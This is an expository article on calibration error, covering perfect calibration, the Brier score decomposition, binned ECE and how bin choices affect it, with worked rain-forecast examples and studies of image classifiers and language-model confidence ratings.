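# Calibration error: measuring the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies

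## What does it mean for predicted probabilities to be calibrated?

Predicted probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which it gave a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days for which it gave a 20% chance, and so on for the other probabilities it states. The idea comes from meteorology, where Cleve Hallenbeck compared rain forecasts with actual rain in 1920. It now applies to anything that outputs a probability, from a clinical risk model to a language model that rates its own answers. Calibration error measures how far a forecaster is from being calibrated, but there is no agreed way to compute it. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counted 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones a year since machine-learning researchers began to study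 the subject seriously.

### Perfect calibration

Each case has a prediction p, a number between 0 and 1, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The residual is y − p. A forecast of a 0.7 probability of rain has a residual of 0.3 if it rains and −0.7 if it stays dry.

To state the definition for a whole population of cases, write X for what the forecaster knows about a case, f(X) for the prediction the forecaster makes from it, and Y for the outcome. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

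E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The E stands for an average over the population, and the upright bar restricts that average to cases with the same prediction. The left side is the frequency of the event among those cases, and the equation requires it to equal the prediction, for every value of the prediction. For example, it rains on 60% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain. Equivalently, the residuals average to zero at every value of the prediction.

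Calibration does not determine a single correct probability for a given day. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain at 60% and another at 30%. This is possible because the two forecasters group that day with different sets of days, and rain is more common in one set than in the other.

A single case cannot show miscalibration unless the prediction was exactly 0 or 1, which one contrary outcome refutes. Suppose the forecast probability of rain was 0.7 and the day stayed dry. The residual is −0.7, but a calibrated forecaster who says 0.7 should expect a dry day three times in ten. As Lane notes, any prediction other than 0 or 1 leaves some error on a single case, even when it is exactly the true probability. Over ten such forecasts, seven rainy days would match the predicted probability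 exactly.

Checking calibration therefore requires pooling cases. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints Hallenbeck's table, which pools 123 rain forecasts into classes ten percentage points wide. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% class, or 53%, so those forecasts were lower than the observed frequency. It followed 7 of the 31 in the 20–29% class, or 23%, which is close to the middle of the class. With so few forecasts in a class, however, a gap can arise by chance. If the true chance of rain was 45% on each of the 15 days in the 40–49% class, eight or more would still be wet about one time in three, so the table is weak evidence that Hallenbeck's forecasts were miscalibrated.

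### The calibration curve and true ECE

The calibration curve maps each predicted probability to the true frequency of the event among all cases with that prediction. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the curve is the diagonal. Where it runs below the diagonal, events happen less often than predicted.

A reliability diagram estimates this curve from a sample. The usual method sorts the predictions into bins and plots the frequency of the event in each bin against the mean prediction there. Bins are needed because predictions on a continuous scale almost never repeat, as Silva Filho and colleagues explain, and calculating a frequency requires several cases. They also warn against the common habit of plotting each point at the centre of its bin, which can put a perfectly calibrated forecaster off the diagonal by up to half a bin's width. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating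 probabilistic classifiers*, found the binned diagram too unstable under ad hoc binning choices. They instead use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the prediction increases and determines the groups from the data.

To get a single number from the calibration curve, one can average its distance from the diagonal. This is the expected calibration error, here called true ECE:

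true ECE = E| E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

The inner average gives the curve. The outer average is of the absolute gap over all cases, so predictions the forecaster makes often count for more. Suppose a weather service forecasts an 80% chance of rain on half of all days and 20% on the other half, and it rains on 70% of the 80% days and 25% of the 20% days. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the true ECE is 0.075. Without the absolute value, the two gaps would partly cancel and average 0.025.

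True ECE is a property of the population. Software prints binned ECE, an estimate that groups the predictions of a finite sample, and most papers report this estimate simply as "ECE". The shared name causes confusion because the two numbers can differ widely. Binned ECE will usually be above zero by chance even for a forecaster whose true ECE is exactly zero. Gopalan and Hu report that the number of cases needed to estimate true ECE can grow with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so for continuous inputs no sample size is guaranteed to be enough without further assumptions.

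### Calibration is not accuracy

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, with a true ECE of zero, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, remarks that it is always reliable (the older word for calibrated) and that most people would agree it is not very informative.

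Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example with two equally common kinds of case. The event has a probability of 0.9 in one kind and 0.1 in the other. A forecaster who always says 0.5 is calibrated, since the event happens half the time overall. A forecaster who tells the two kinds apart and says 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly is also calibrated. Both forecasters have zero calibration error, so no measure of it can distinguish them.

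They do differ in sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define this as the concentration of the forecasts, which for a yes-or-no event comes down to how close the predictions lie to 0 or 1. One can compute sharpness without seeing a single outcome, and on its own it is worth nothing, since anybody can say 0 or 1 all day. Their advice is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. (The word has had other uses. In the 1960s literature "sharpness" is a part of the Brier score, and Bröcker gives it as another name for resolution, which comes up below.)

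### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score rewards both qualities at once. It is the mean of the squared residuals, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)².

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. The original score sums over both "rain" and "no rain", so it is twice as large as the modern one. The paper's example has ten forecasts and three wet days. On the modern scale, the forecasts scored 0.095, compared with 0.21 for saying 0.3 every time and 0.22 for 0.2 every time.

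The reason honesty pays is a line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the prediction is p, the expected squared residual is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The left-hand term is zero only when p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The right-hand term remains no matter how good the forecaster is.

In 1973 Allan Murphy split the score of a whole set of forecasts into three parts. Suppose the forecaster uses only K different values, P₁ to P_K. The value P_k goes to n_k of the N cases, and the event happens in o_k of those. Let ō be the frequency of the event overall. Then, in the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*,

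Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N) (o_k/n_k − P_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N) (o_k/n_k − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō).

Reliability is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and despite its name, its best value is zero. Resolution grows as the frequencies in the different groups move away from the overall frequency, so higher is better. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency, and no forecaster can change it. In Brier's example, saying 0.2 every time when it rains three times in ten gives a reliability of (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01, a resolution of zero and an uncertainty of 0.21, so the score is 0.01 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.22, as above.

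Siegert derives the terms from a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each prediction with the frequency of the event in its group. Reliability is how much this replacement improves the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than the constant one. Bröcker showed that every strictly proper score decomposes in the same way. When one bins continuous predictions first, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the predictions vary within each bin.

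In the earlier example, where the two kinds of case have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a timid forecaster might tell them apart but predict 0.7 and 0.3.

| Predictions | True ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The timid forecaster is off by 0.2 in every group and still has a far better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated constant forecast. Recalibration would lower the timid forecaster's score to 0.09 but would not improve the constant forecast's score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that recalibration can reduce only the reliability term and cannot restore information that was lost in the predictions.

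A Brier score alone does not measure calibration. Comparing scores across datasets is even less reliable, because the uncertainty inherent in the outcomes also affects the score and can outweigh everything else. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated patients whose true risks were known. Predictions equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.168 for smoking. For osteoporosis, which only 7% of the patients had, they scored 0.054. Adding 0.1 to every osteoporosis prediction, a large error for such a rare condition, raised the score only to 0.064.

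Even on the same data, predictions with equal scores can differ in calibration. In another of Hoessly's simulations, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predictions that were always 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.176, as did predictions that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low. The always-high predictions are miscalibrated nearly everywhere. The predictions with random errors are almost calibrated, because the errors cancel among cases with the same prediction, except close to 0 and 1.

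It is a mistake to judge predictions by calibration error alone. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that Gupta and Ramdas had proposed in 2022 and evaluated only by calibration error. The method replaces each class probability with the observed frequency in its bin and does not rescale the results to sum to one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it reduced the average reliability term of seven classifiers from 0.063 to 0.009 (Resin multiplies all scores by 100). But the Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83, and the share of misclassified pictures rose from 4.9% to 11%. That is hard to call an improvement, so reports of calibration error should also include a proper score or an accuracy figure.

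### More than two classes

The definition extends in three common ways to a classifier that gives a probability to each of many possible answers. Top-label calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration, concerns only the answer with the highest probability. Among cases where that probability is 0.8, the top answer should be right 80% of the time. Class-wise calibration requires a match in each class separately, so that among all pictures with a 0.3 probability of "cat", 30% are cats. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies of all the classes among cases that received that same list. Full calibration implies the other two, but class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues construct a class-wise calibrated classifier whose top answer has probability 0.4 in 20 cases and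 is right in only 7 of them, or 35%. Lane describes top-label calibration as the most common form, and it is the only one that anyone can check when a system reports just its best answer and a confidence. It also reduces to the binary case, with the top probability as the prediction and an outcome of 1 if the top answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Any measure for a single probability and a yes-or-no outcome therefore applies unchanged, including all the measures in the following sections.

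## How is calibration error computed from bins?

Binned ECE replaces the calibration curve with a handful of averages, one for each group of similar predictions. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose the number of bins, B, and a rule for placing the boundaries between them.
2. Put each case into a bin according to its prediction, ignoring its outcome.
3. In each bin, compute the mean prediction and the outcome frequency, which is the share of cases where the event happened.
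4. Take the absolute difference between the two. This is the bin's gap.
5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all cases, and add up the results.

Write n for the number of cases, n_b for the number in bin b, ȳ_b for the outcome frequency in that bin and p̄_b for the mean prediction there. Then

binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) |ȳ_b − p̄_b|.

One can get the same number from the residuals, because a bin's gap multiplied by n_b is the absolute value of the sum of its residuals. To do this, one can sum the residuals in each bin, take the absolute value of each sum, add these values together and divide by n. The absolute value has to be taken after summing each bin, so that positive and negative residuals in the same bin can cancel.

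The result lies between 0 and 1. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that it reaches 1 only for a classifier that is always certain and always wrong. They prefer the name "estimated calibration error" for the binned measure.

### A worked example

The following twelve rain forecasts are invented, and later sections use them again.

| Case | Prediction | Outcome | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
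| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1 | +0.58 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 1 | +0.52 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 1 | +0.48 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 1 | +0.42 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 |

It rained on six of the twelve days and the mean prediction was 0.5, so the forecasts were right on average. But it rained every time the prediction was between 0.42 and 0.58, and it stayed dry both times the prediction was 0.65 or 0.75.

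Three bins of equal width have their boundaries at 1/3 and 2/3.

| Bin | Cases | Mean prediction | Outcome frequency | Gap | Sum of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 3 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 0.150 | −0.45 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 6 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 | +1.00 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.667 | 0.183 | −0.55 |

The absolute values of the three sums add up to 2.00, so binned ECE is 2.00/12 = 0.167. The signs, which binned ECE leaves out, show that these forecasts were too low in the middle bin and too high in the other two.

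Binned ECE also depends on which probability goes into the bins. The calculation above uses the probability of rain. A top-label calculation uses the probability of the more likely outcome, so a 0.05 chance of rain becomes a 0.95 chance of a dry day. With the same three bins, the lowest is then empty. The middle bin has six cases with a mean confidence of 0.583, half of them right, and the top bin has six with a mean of 0.85, five of them right. Binned ECE falls to 0.05, even though the forecasts and the weather are the same, because some errors on the "rain" side now cancel errors on the "dry" side. A report of ECE on a yes-or-no task should therefore state which version it used.

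### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals of length 1/B. Their boundaries do not depend on the data, so two forecasters have the same bins. But the number of cases in each bin can vary widely. Lane describes an image classifier whose low-confidence bins had very few cases, with none in the lowest two. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, while a bin with two or three cases adds a very noisy gap with a small weight.

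Equal-mass bins are made by sorting the cases by prediction and cutting the list into B parts with the same number of cases each, so every bin's gap has the same weight, 1/B. Where predictions are sparse, a bin may have to cover a wide range of them, and Lane notes that it cannot show how accuracy varies within that range. Tied predictions can also end up in different bins. If 40 of 100 predictions are exactly 0.9, ten equal-mass bins must split them over several bins, and the result can depend on how the software sorted them. In the twelve-case example, using three equal-mass bins of four cases each would double the result to 0.333.

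The most common convention puts a prediction that falls exactly on a boundary in the lower bin, so the bins run from just above 0 to 0.1, from just above 0.1 to 0.2, and so on. This leaves no bin for a prediction of exactly 0. That doesn't matter for top-label confidence, which is never 0, but in a yes-or-no task the lowest bin must include 0.

### Absolute or root-mean-square

Binned ECE averages the absolute gaps. The root-mean-square calibration error squares them, averages the squares with the same weights and takes the square root:

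RMS calibration error = √( Σ_b (n_b/n) (ȳ_b − p̄_b)² ).

The root-mean-square version is never smaller than binned ECE computed from the same bins, and the two are equal only when every non-empty bin has the same gap. The three gaps in the example are so similar that the root-mean-square version is 0.1671, against 0.1667 for binned ECE. The two differ more when calibration is much worse in one part of the range than in the rest. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with 30 predictions in five bins. The worst bin has seven cases with a mean prediction of 0.77, but the event happened in only two of them. Binned ECE for this example is 0.19, and the root-mean-square version, computed from the same table, is 0.25.

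The choice depends on whether one large gap should count for more than several small ones. The absolute version is easier to explain, because an ECE of 0.05 means that predictions are off by five percentage points on average, as far as the bins can show. Squaring has an advantage in hypothesis tests. Lane reports that on synthetic data with known miscalibration, tests based on squared gaps missed it less often than tests based on absolute gaps. Some papers call the root-mean-square version simply "the calibration error", so the name alone does not identify the formula. (Keeping only the largest gap, here 0.183, gives the maximum calibration error.)

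### Where the measure came from

Meteorologists used the same method decades before it had this name. Hallenbeck's 1920 table used bins. In 1963 Frederick Sanders split the Brier score into two parts, one of which is the reliability term. Its square root is the root-mean-square calibration error, with groups of identical forecasts as the bins. Psychologists took up similar methods in the 1970s to study how well people judge their own knowledge. Silva Filho and colleagues trace top-label calibration to the "half-range" method from this work, which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues described in 1977. It uses only the probability a person gives to the answer they chose.

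In medicine the usual tool was a significance test. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow introduced it in 1980 for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic also squares the gaps, but it scales each one by the variation to expect from chance:

HL = Σ_b n_b (ȳ_b − p̄_b)² / ( p̄_b (1 − p̄_b) ).

One version uses ten equal-mass bins and another uses ten equal-width bins. If the predictions are calibrated, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, for which Lane gives B − 2 degrees of freedom. An unusually large value under that distribution is evidence of miscalibration.

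The test checks whether chance could explain the gaps, while binned ECE measures how big they are. In the three-bin example the statistic is 1.99, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level with one degree of freedom. Twelve cases are far too few for the test, since Lane puts satisfactory power at 400 or more. If each of the twelve cases occurred ten times, binned ECE would still be 0.167, but the statistic would rise to 19.9 and the test would firmly reject calibration. For the same reason, a very large sample makes the test reject predictions whose errors are too small to matter. Lane considers this a handicap when comparing classifiers, because hardly any real classifier is perfectly calibrated.

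The game theorists Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used a similar formula in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). Their score averages the squared gaps between each distinct probability a forecaster states and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster states that probability. They proved that a forecaster who picks predictions partly at random can bring this score close to zero in the long run, whatever the sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about the events being predicted.

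The name "expected calibration error" came from machine learning. In *Binary Classifier Calibration*, Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) defined it and the maximum calibration error as two simple statistics that summarise a reliability diagram. They sorted the predictions into ten bins and weighted each gap by the share of cases in its bin, but their definition does not specify whether the bins have equal width or equal mass. Most later papers cite their 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, which introduced a new recalibration method.

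A 2014 paper used expected calibration error (ECE) to compare ways of correcting a classifier's probabilities. One method, histogram binning, replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. The paper proved that the method's ECE shrinks towards zero at a rate of √(B/N), where B is the number of bins and N is the number of cases used to fit it. In one test on simulated data, histogram binning reduced the ECE of a simple classifier from 0.28 to 0.07. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the classifier's outputs, left it at 0.28.

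The measure became standard for neural networks after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used it as their main metric in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Most people now have their version in mind, which uses top-label confidence, equal-width bins and absolute gaps, and weights each bin by its number of cases. They used 15 bins. A reliability diagram alone does not show how many cases each bin holds.

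Their main finding drew attention to the subject. A five-layer image classifier of a type from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. In their experiments, ECE grew as networks became deeper and wider, though they did not claim to have shown the cause. They also found that temperature scaling, a very simple fix that divides the network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them to probabilities, worked well on most datasets.

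*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) credits ECE with prompting a surge of work on calibrated neural networks. ECE is still used, but the earlier finding has held up less well. Lane cites later work by Matthias Minderer and colleagues, who found that a network's architecture affected calibration more than its size did and that some recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated.

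### Which settings are in use now

There is still no agreed number of bins. Lane describes 10, 15 and 20 as the usual choices and calls them arbitrary. Software defaults vary more widely. In version 1.0.0 of TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation measures for neural networks, *Calibration Error* defaults to 15 equal-width bins and absolute gaps, with an option to use the root-mean-square version. MAPIE, a Python library for estimating uncertainty, defaults to 50 bins and lets users choose between equal-width and quantile-based (equal-mass) bins. Its documentation cites the 2015 paper by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, who had defined the measure with ten bins in 2014. On a test set of 1,000 cases, 15 bins hold an average of about 67 cases each, and 50 bins hold 20. Two people who both report "ECE" with default settings may therefore have calculated different quantities.

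Recent papers differ as well:

- *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a 2026 study of tissue images from several centres, uses 15 equal-mass bins. The reason it gives is that when one class is much rarer than the other, equal-width bins can leave the high-confidence end empty. Because ECE depends on the binning, the study also reports two measures that need no bins.
- *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, a 2026 paper on coding clinical documents, uses equally spaced bins, as Guo and colleagues did.
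- *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* (2025) reports ECE alongside the adaptive calibration error, which is Lane's term for a version with equal-mass bins.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, recommends ECE as the default measure for comparing models but gives no default number of bins, so students have to choose it themselves. One rule of thumb in the notes is to take the square root of the number of cases and round up, which gives 4 bins for the twelve forecasts above and 100 for a test set of 10,000. The notes add that no rule always works, and that the aim should be roughly equal numbers of cases in each bin, with no bins empty.

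Papers also weight the bins differently, which is easier to miss. Valdenegro-Toro also defines a "calibration error" that adds up the gaps without weights, which gives 0.50 for the three-bin example. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) uses ECE for sums that weight each bin by its width instead of its number of cases. A bin's width runs from its lowest prediction to the lowest prediction in the next bin. For the twelve forecasts, this changes the result only slightly, from 0.167 to 0.158.

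Weighting bins by width instead of by number of cases can make a large difference when the predictions are bunched together. Suppose 95% of a model's predictions are above 0.9, where the gap is 0.01, and the other 5% are below 0.9, where the gap is 0.2 in every bin. Weighting by cases gives 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.02. Weighting by width gives 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.18, which is nine times as much.

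The width-weighted sum estimates the area between the calibration curve and the diagonal, so every part of the range counts equally, however rarely the model uses it. Lane also describes ordinary binned ECE as this area, but that is accurate only if the predictions are spread evenly. Only the case-weighted sum estimates true ECE, which averages over cases. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove their results about the weaknesses of "ECE" for the width-weighted version. Those results would need to be checked separately for the case-weighted version, which most software reports.

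## Why does the result depend on the choice of bins?

The twelve rain forecasts have a binned ECE of 0.167 with three equal-width bins. Changing only the bins can make it as low as 0 or as high as 0.367.

| Bins | Sums of residuals, lowest bin first | Total of absolute values | Binned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2, equal width | +0.30, −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.050 |
| 3, equal width | −0.45, +1.00, −0.55 | 2.00 | 0.167 |
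| 3, equal mass | −0.80, +2.00, −1.20 | 4.00 | 0.333 |
| 5, equal width | −0.20, −0.60, +2.00, −1.40, +0.20 | 4.40 | 0.367 |

With a single bin, the residuals cancel completely because the forecasts were right on average. The two rows with three bins differ only in which bins contain cases 4 and 9, two dry days with residuals of −0.35 and −0.65. Equal-width bins put both days in the middle bin, where they cancel half of the +2.00 from the four wet days. Equal-mass bins put them in the outer bins, whose sums are already negative, so the result doubles.

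The result cannot exceed 0.367 for any choice of bins. With five equal-width bins, the residuals within each bin all have the same sign, so none cancel, and splitting the bins further would leave the total at 4.40.

Errors of opposite sign cancel within wide bins, which lowers the measured calibration error. In bins with few cases, chance variation counts as error and raises the result. Moving a bin edge can also raise or lower the result by putting a case in a different bin.

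### Opposite errors cancel in wide bins

Jeremy Nixon and colleagues construct an extreme case in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. A classifier gives 450 answers with a confidence of 0.52, all of them wrong, and 550 answers with a confidence of 0.58, all of them right. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and 55% of them are right, so binned ECE is 0.003. Twenty bins would separate the two groups at 0.55 and raise binned ECE to 0.465.

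With unlimited data there would be no chance variation, and binned ECE could only be too low. To prove this, write r for the height of the calibration curve above the diagonal at a given prediction, which is negative where the curve runs below it. Let 1_b equal 1 for cases in bin b and 0 for all others. Then

binned ECE = Σ_b |E[r·1_b]| ≤ Σ_b E[|r|·1_b] = E|r| = true ECE.

The middle step follows from the triangle inequality, since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. The two sides are equal if the calibration curve stays on one side of the diagonal within each bin. So a model that is overconfident at every confidence level has the same binned ECE with one bin as with a hundred, apart from random sampling variation.

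Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved the same inequality for the root-mean-square version. They also showed that for any set of bins fixed in advance, there are data for which the binned error is exactly 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In their construction, the predictions in each bin are too low half the time and too high the other half. This requires the calibration curve to swing from one extreme to the other inside a bin, which few real models are likely to do. But no finite sample can rule it out, so no number of bins guarantees a small understatement without some assumption about the curve.

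The triangle inequality also means that splitting a bin in two can never lower binned ECE, and this holds for a finite sample too. (More bins can still give a lower result if they do not subdivide the old ones. Four equal-width bins give 0.158 for the twelve forecasts, slightly less than three.)

Kumar and colleagues used finer bins to look for hidden error in a real model. They recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with Platt scaling, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 other photographs using equal-mass bins. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose as they added more. They concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin figure. They found a similar result on CIFAR-10. Cancellation within bins would explain the rise, but the rise alone doesn't prove it, because sampling noise also increases the measured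 error as the bins get smaller.

### Chance counts as error in small bins

Suppose a bin has n_b cases, all with predictions close to p, and the predictions are perfectly calibrated. The outcome frequency will still differ from p by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). It is too high about as often as it is too low, but binned ECE takes the absolute value, so every deviation adds to the error. If the deviations follow a bell curve, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation:

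expected gap ≈ √( 2p(1 − p) / (π n_b) ).

For a forecaster whose true ECE is zero, 1,000 predictions near 0.5 give an expected binned ECE of about 0.04 with ten bins of 100 cases and 0.13 with 100 bins of ten cases. With one case in each bin, binned ECE would be about 0.5, since every residual is close to 0.5 or −0.5. The noise is smaller for confident predictions, and a bin of 100 cases with predictions near 0.95 has an expected gap of 0.017.

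Noise adds much less to the result when the predictions are badly miscalibrated. In a bin of 100 cases with predictions near 0.5 that are all too low by 0.10, chance makes the gap smaller about as often as it makes it larger, and the expected gap is 0.101. If the predictions are too low by only 0.02, the expected gap is 0.043, barely above the 0.040 expected with perfect calibration. Binned ECE therefore overstates the error most for the models that are closest to being calibrated.

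With only twelve cases, the noise is very large. The last column below shows the average binned ECE that the same twelve predictions would have if they were perfectly calibrated, with each day having exactly the stated chance of rain.

| Bins | Binned ECE of the twelve forecasts | Average under perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2, equal width | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3, equal width | 0.17 | 0.17 |
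| 3, equal mass | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5, equal width | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 12, one case each | 0.37 | 0.36 |

With three equal-width bins, the calibration error of these forecasts is no higher than a calibrated forecaster would get by chance, on average. With three equal-mass bins, it is twice the chance level. With five bins, the error is higher still, but so is the chance level. With one case per bin, the error is again about what chance would produce.

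Using more bins reduces cancellation but increases noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an upper limit for each effect. They assume that the calibration curve is never steeper than some slope L, which excludes the wild swings in the example by Kumar and colleagues. With B equal-width bins and n cases, cancellation can then hide an error of at most (1 + L)/B, and the average error from sampling is at most √(2B ln 2 / n). The sum of these limits is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of n. Even then, the sum shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many cases. They found the same rate for equal-mass bins.

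These worst-case limits are too loose to be useful for choosing the number of bins. With L = 1 and 1,000 cases, the sum is smallest at about 23 bins, where it still allows an error of 0.27. The analysis does show that binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on true ECE. On average, binned ECE computed from a sample overestimates the value the same bins would give with unlimited data, and that value underestimates true ECE.

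*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) likewise attributes underestimates to too few bins and overestimates to too many, and proposes comparing cases with neighbouring predictions instead. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, agree, obtain the same cube-root rate, and add another source of error. In medical datasets, the "outcome" is often an annotator's judgment, which may be wrong. Collecting more cases reduces the sampling noise but generally does not remove this error.

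### A case that crosses a bin edge makes the result jump

With two equal-width bins, the twelve forecasts have a binned ECE of 0.05. Case 7 has a prediction of 0.52, just above the edge between the bins. If the prediction were 0.50, the case would fall in the lower bin. The sums of residuals would change from +0.30 and −0.30 to +0.80 and −0.78, and binned ECE would rise to 0.132. Nearly all of the increase comes from the case changing bins, so a change from 0.5001 to 0.5000 would have almost the same effect.

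For the same reason, the result depends on which bin gets a prediction that falls exactly on an edge. With four equal-width bins, the predictions for cases 3 and 10 fall on the edges at 0.25 and 0.75. Binned ECE is 0.158 if the software puts such cases in the lower bin and 0.125 if it puts them in the upper one.

A single case can change binned ECE by at most 2/n when it crosses an edge, since its residual leaves one sum and joins another. That is negligible in a sample of 10,000. But the jump can be large in any sample if many cases share the same prediction, because they all cross together. (True ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the predictions, even though it has no bins.)

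Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers tend to repeat a few round values. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most confidence ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were one of two or three values, such as 95 and 100. The paper reports the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for six bin counts between 5 and 50. The results for 10 and 20 bins differed by up to about 13% in relative terms.

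Suppose a model gives 500 answers with 95% confidence and 500 with 100% confidence, and gets 485 right in each group. It is underconfident by 0.02 in the first group and overconfident by 0.03 in the second. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, so the errors partly cancel and binned ECE is 0.005. With twenty bins, the groups are separated if predictions on an edge go into the lower bin, and binned ECE is 0.025. For a model like this, grouping answers by their exact stated confidence avoids the problem, as long as each value occurs often enough.

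### Experiments with image classifiers

Both main experimental studies of binning used image classifiers designed in the mid-2010s. Nixon and colleagues compared eight recalibration methods on one CIFAR-10 classifier. They ranked the methods by calibration error with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average agreement was 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. So with the common equal-width bins, the number of bins strongly affected which method looked best.

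They also ranked the same eight methods with 32 variants of calibration error. The variants differed in the type of bins and in four other choices, such as whether to square the gaps. Six of the eight methods came first under at least one variant. Temperature scaling came first under the usual top-label ECE with equal-width bins, but fifth when only the bins were changed to equal-mass.

Such reversals are less surprising given how small the errors were. In another of their experiments on CIFAR-10, histogram binning reduced binned ECE from 0.024 to 0.007. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, the size of CIFAR-10's, even a perfectly calibrated classifier with an average confidence of 95% could have a binned ECE of up to about 0.007 by chance with 15 equal-mass bins. Rankings of the better recalibration methods may therefore have depended largely on noise.

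The true calibration error of a real classifier is unknown, so it is hard to say which bins give the closest estimate. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by using simulations. They started from the outputs of ten classifiers, covering four network designs and three image datasets. For each classifier, they fitted one smooth curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its calibration curve, then drew 1,000 artificial test sets of each size from the fitted curves. Because they knew the curves, they could calculate the true error and compare it with the estimates from 15 bins. They used the root-mean-square version of calibration error throughout.

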